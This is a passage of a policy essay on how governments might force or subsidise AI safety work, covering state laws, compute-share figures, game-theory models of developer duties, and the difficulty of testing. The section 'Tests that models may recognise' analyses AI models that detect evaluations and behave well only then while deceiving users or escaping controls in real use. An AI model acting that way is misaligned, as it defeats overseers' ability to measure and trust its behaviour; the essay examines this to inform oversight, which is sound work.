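Lobbying and litigation may offer the best return, because a company that defeats a rule saves the whole cost of complying. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have caused the change, but a company that had invested early to meet the 2024 law would have gained little.

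According to the same article, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. These attempts can still weaken a state deadline, because a company that expects the federal government to cancel a rule has less reason to prepare for it.

### Safety's share of staff, computing power and publications

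To see whether a mandate had redirected research, a government would need to know how much research companies were doing before it. Nobody outside the companies has good figures. One of the few in circulation comes from the law professor Yonathan Arbel, who writes in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that OpenAI promised a safety team 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" and later left it with 1 to 2 percent.

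Arbel is repeating the figure and did not measure it himself, and the two percentages may be shares of different totals. Twenty percent of the computing power a company owns today becomes 2 percent of its total if the total grows tenfold. OpenAI may well have broken its promise, but these numbers are poor evidence of how far it fell short, and they cover only one team at one company.

Staff figures have a similar problem. Anthropic moved product engineers to other work in April 2026, but only some of that work would count as safety research. OpenAI has estimated how much extra computing it takes to run monitoring, but the estimate does not show how much the company spends on finding a cheaper method.

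Counts of safety publications are hard to interpret because a company may keep its best security methods secret, and a paper on making models follow instructions could count as safety research, product development or both. Outside graders therefore mostly rely on what companies disclose. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The other four may have run such tests without reporting them.

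ARI's blueprint would improve the data somewhat. Developers would report every quarter how much of their computing power went to autonomous AI work in each of four categories of research, and the public would see summaries for the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight. Estimates such as hours of researcher time saved would only supplement these figures, because they depend on companies' judgement. The filings would still miss much of what human researchers do, because they would measure work that AI systems do on their own.

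### Models of who should bear the duty

After a frontier developer trains a general AI model, another company may adapt it for hospitals or banks. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study which of the two companies a safety rule should bind.

In the simplest version of their model, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the technology to safety level x, and the specialist raises it to a final level y or leaves it there. Buyers pay more for safer products, and each further improvement costs more than the last. If revenue equals y and the companies split it equally, their profits are:

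developer's profit = y/2 − x²

specialist's profit = y/2 − (y − x)²

Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. A rule that binds only the specialist can make it less safe:

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
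| Developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the developer stops investing in safety because it knows the law will make the specialist do the work. The specialist does only the minimum the law requires, which is less than the two companies would have achieved without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A rule that binds both companies can make both richer, because each would gain from more safety if it could trust the other to contribute.

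This result is relevant to the dispute over state laws. The June draft in the House would have let states regulate how businesses use AI but not how developers build it. If states set modest safety levels for those businesses while federal law required only disclosure and audits from developers, the arrangement would resemble the second row of the table. The three state laws avoid this problem because they bind developers, but they set no minimum level of safety.

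The model has serious limits. It assumes that the regulator can measure safety, nobody cheats, the developer has no rivals, and buyers always reward safety. Most importantly here, it assumes that the cost of each level of safety never changes, so it can show who would pay for safety under a rule but not whether the rule would lead anyone to invent a cheaper method.

An older model includes the race between developers. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), teams compete for a large prize. A team that takes precautions spends resources on them and moves at speed 1. A team that skips them moves at a higher speed, s, but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy earns more.

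When the prize is large, whether teams take precautions depends on the probability of disaster. If it is above 1 − 1/(3s), they take precautions without any pressure. If it is below 1 − 1/s, they skip precautions and do better on average as a result. In between, they would all be better off taking precautions, but they skip them because the faster team wins. For s = 1.5, this middle range is 33 to 78 percent.

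Han and colleagues found that punishing careless teams can make them more careful but can also hold back innovation too much. Rewarding careful teams avoids that problem in several scenarios and may speed up development. However, in the model, other teams deliver the punishments and rewards and slow their own progress to do so, so the comparison does not apply directly to government fines and subsidies.

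The model also includes only the harm a disaster does to the team that caused it. That is why skipping precautions can be the better choice in the model when the chance of disaster is 30 percent. If harm to everyone else were included, precautions would be worth taking at much lower probabilities, and there would be a case for rules under a wider range of conditions.

### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows what to require. Arbel, who favours subsidies, writes that scores on many safety tests rise and fall with a model's general ability. A developer could therefore meet a target on such a test by building a more capable model, which might be more dangerous. A rule based on today's tests could also lock in today's methods, just as the 1979 scrubber standard turned inventors away from cleaning coal before it is burned.

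Even deciding which models to cover is difficult. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a rule for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect measure of what a model can do and wants the regulator to revise its threshold regularly.

Safety may also get cheaper without a rule. Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper partly because of general progress in models and software. Another reason for the United States to wait is that it could learn from EU enforcement before writing its own rules, since the same few developers sell in both markets. It learned from Japanese and German experience with nitrogen oxide controls in the same way.

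Politicians more often defend waiting as a way to stay ahead of China. Vice President Vance said in 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for such a short-lived lead. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a permanent lead. But the shrinking gap also weakens the case for a purely national mandate, because dangerous abilities would soon reach developers the mandate did not cover.

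Abiri goes too far in claiming that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". California's mandate helped Tesla but contributed little to the batteries. His claim that well-designed rules need not stop innovation is better supported.

Good tests may not be developed without a mandate, which weakens the case for waiting. NHTSA improved its crash dummy because it had a rule to enforce. A developer has commercial reasons to measure how well its model writes software, but much less reason to publish a reliable measure of how often the model deceives people.

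### The case for forcing now

ARI's blueprint is the most detailed of these plans. It would cover companies that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would need a framework for five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. A federal regulator would set minimum standards and raise them at regular intervals.

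Two features could make the plan technology-forcing. The regulator would consider what companies have shown to be feasible when setting the minimum, but could require more. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work on the model should stop until they resolved the matter. A company could lose far more from a stopped release than from a fine, so it would have a strong reason to develop good safeguards early.

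ARI argues for acting now because voluntary promises have failed. It says all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge supports this. A binding rule would also free developers from the fear that rivals will overtake them by spending less on safety. Finally, companies can recover from an unnecessary rule more easily than a country can from an engineered epidemic.

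The blueprint has a built-in ratchet effect. If a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator may require it of everyone in the next cycle, and the public's margin of safety could never fall again. In Puller's model, rivalry offsets the resulting disincentive to innovate only if competitors cannot easily copy the invention, and AI safety techniques are often easy to copy once someone has described them. Companies might therefore do less research than ARI hopes, or keep the results to themselves.

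The blueprint also leaves the hardest decision to the regulator. It names the risks but sets no measurable level of safety and no date for reaching one. If officials set the minimum at the best current methods, the rule would spread known techniques to weaker developers while requiring little of the leading one. That would be worth doing, but it would not force anyone to develop new technology.

### The case for subsidising first

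Arbel first argues for tax credits on political grounds. In April 2026 he saw little appetite in Washington for mandates, whereas tax credits impose no costs on developers and don't require senators to vote for restricting American companies. The elections have since weakened this argument, but his second one does not depend on them. "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI," he writes, so a government should pay for research to find out what a later mandate should require.

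He proposes a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the 1983 law that encouraged companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. The credit would change how a research director assigns the next team of engineers, even at frontier developers that already have plenty of money. Customers could also get a credit, perhaps 10 percent, for using AI systems with a safety certificate, which would extend the incentive to foreign developers that want American customers. Other rewards would include government contracts, patents with compulsory licensing at modest rates, and a presidential medal.

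The main difficulty with subsidizing safety research is deciding what to pay for. A company could claim a credit for work it was going to do anyway, even if, as Arbel thinks, it would be irrational to disguise ordinary research as safety research to win a modest subsidy. If a developer raises its safety spending from $100 million to $110 million, a 20 percent credit on the total costs the government $22 million for $10 million of extra research. The same credit on the increase alone would cost $2 million and give the company the same reason to spend more, as long as it could not relabel other work as safety research.

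A customer credit requires a reliable certificate, so the problem of testing remains. A developer would gain as much by fooling the certifier as by fooling a regulator. Arbel's proposal therefore avoids some of the political obstacles to a mandate but not the technical ones.

His main example also suggests that subsidising a safety invention does not ensure that people use it. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let other companies use it. Federal law required seat belts only nine years later, and by Arbel's account decades passed before people everywhere wore three-point belts. The invention was free and proven, but it spread slowly while companies and drivers could ignore it. He also cites a voluntary workplace programme whose members have injury rates about 50 percent below average, but workplaces that are already safer are more likely to join.

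Subsidies seem best suited to problems for which nobody has a working method, such as checking a highly capable model's goals. They are a poor substitute for a mandate when a method works but companies don't want to pay for it.

### Tests that models may recognise

The successful historical rules targeted something measurable, but some AI dangers are much easier to measure than others. Misuse is the easier case because testers can try to get forbidden help from a model and count how often they succeed, as they did with Anthropic's classifiers. To verify with 95 percent confidence that a model meets a strict limit, such as less than one failure in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure. They also have to guess which tricks real attackers will try.

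It is harder to test whether a model would deceive its users or escape its controls, because the model may recognise the test. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a rate of about 0.1 percent. Running a million tests instead of a thousand would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

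Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect an emissions test, but an AI model could learn during training to detect when it is being tested, without anyone intending it. A strict limit might make this worse, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes may end up selecting one that is good at recognising tests.

Regulators can partly remedy this by examining records of what models do in ordinary use, much as road tests eventually caught Volkswagen, and by inspecting the developer's work directly. ARI proposes that federal teams do both, with a permanent oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks. For now, a numerical limit is more credible for misuse and security than for a model's hidden aims. A rule on hidden aims might work better if it required specific precautions, such as limits on what an agent can access, though that would make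 it closer to a technology standard.

### Technical routes, suppliers and time

Developers already have filters, isolated test environments and ways to monitor agents, so a mandate to improve these would resemble the demand for a longer-lasting catalyst. They have no comparable starting point for proving that a very capable model has safe aims. Security against the most capable state hackers falls in between, because engineers know many of the necessary measures but RAND did not think any company could yet put them all together.

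AI safety has a weaker supplier industry than catalysts or scrubbers had. Developers make most of their safeguards themselves, so a regulator has few outside suppliers like the catalyst maker Engelhard to ask whether a limit is achievable. An outside company can build a filter for what goes into and comes out of a model, but it can hardly improve the training of a model it has no access to. Competing developers may be a more likely source of new methods, since any of them could license one to the others, as Goodrich did with vinyl chloride.

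Audit requirements would at least create customers for independent testers. ARI says no healthy market for such firms exists, so its blueprint has the government do all the examining at first. Later, each developer would hire one approved firm for each kind of risk, and eventually the government would assign a second firm. Fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controls, and no firm could earn too much of its revenue from one developer. These are sensible precautions against auditors depending on the companies they check. But a firm that can show a safeguard fails may not be able to supply a better one.

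Time is the condition that fits AI worst. Congress gave carmakers about four years to meet the 1970 limits, while developers release new models every few months. The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. That may be enough time to find a danger but is rarely enough to invent a protection against it. If the NSA recommended a safeguard that did not exist, the developer would have to hold the model back and look for one while its rivals continued. However, the bill also lets a company release its model if the government misses its deadline, so an understaffed agency could make the rule ineffective.

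A longer deadline has the opposite problem, because a limit written for today's models may be irrelevant in four years. Congress could instead announce well in advance which safeguards a company will need once its models reach a given ability. Developers could then begin research before the requirement applied, as Anthropic did under its own policy, but a regulator rather than the developer would decide when a model had reached that ability.

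Automated research could change how much time companies need. AI systems already help develop new ones, and they could also do safety research. The time saved would depend on how much people still have to check. Suppose a new safeguard takes eight months of design and experiments and four months of checking. If AI systems did the first part ten times faster, the project would still take almost five months. ARI warns that results may arrive too quickly for supervisors to assess them properly, and a flawed safeguard that everyone trusts could be worse than none.

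Someone who expects automation to make safeguards much cheaper within two years has a good reason to delay an expensive mandate. But the same automation would speed up work on more capable models, so the danger could grow just as quickly. Companies would still have to divide their computing power between safety and capabilities research, and without a requirement or a subsidy, most of it would probably go to whatever they could sell.
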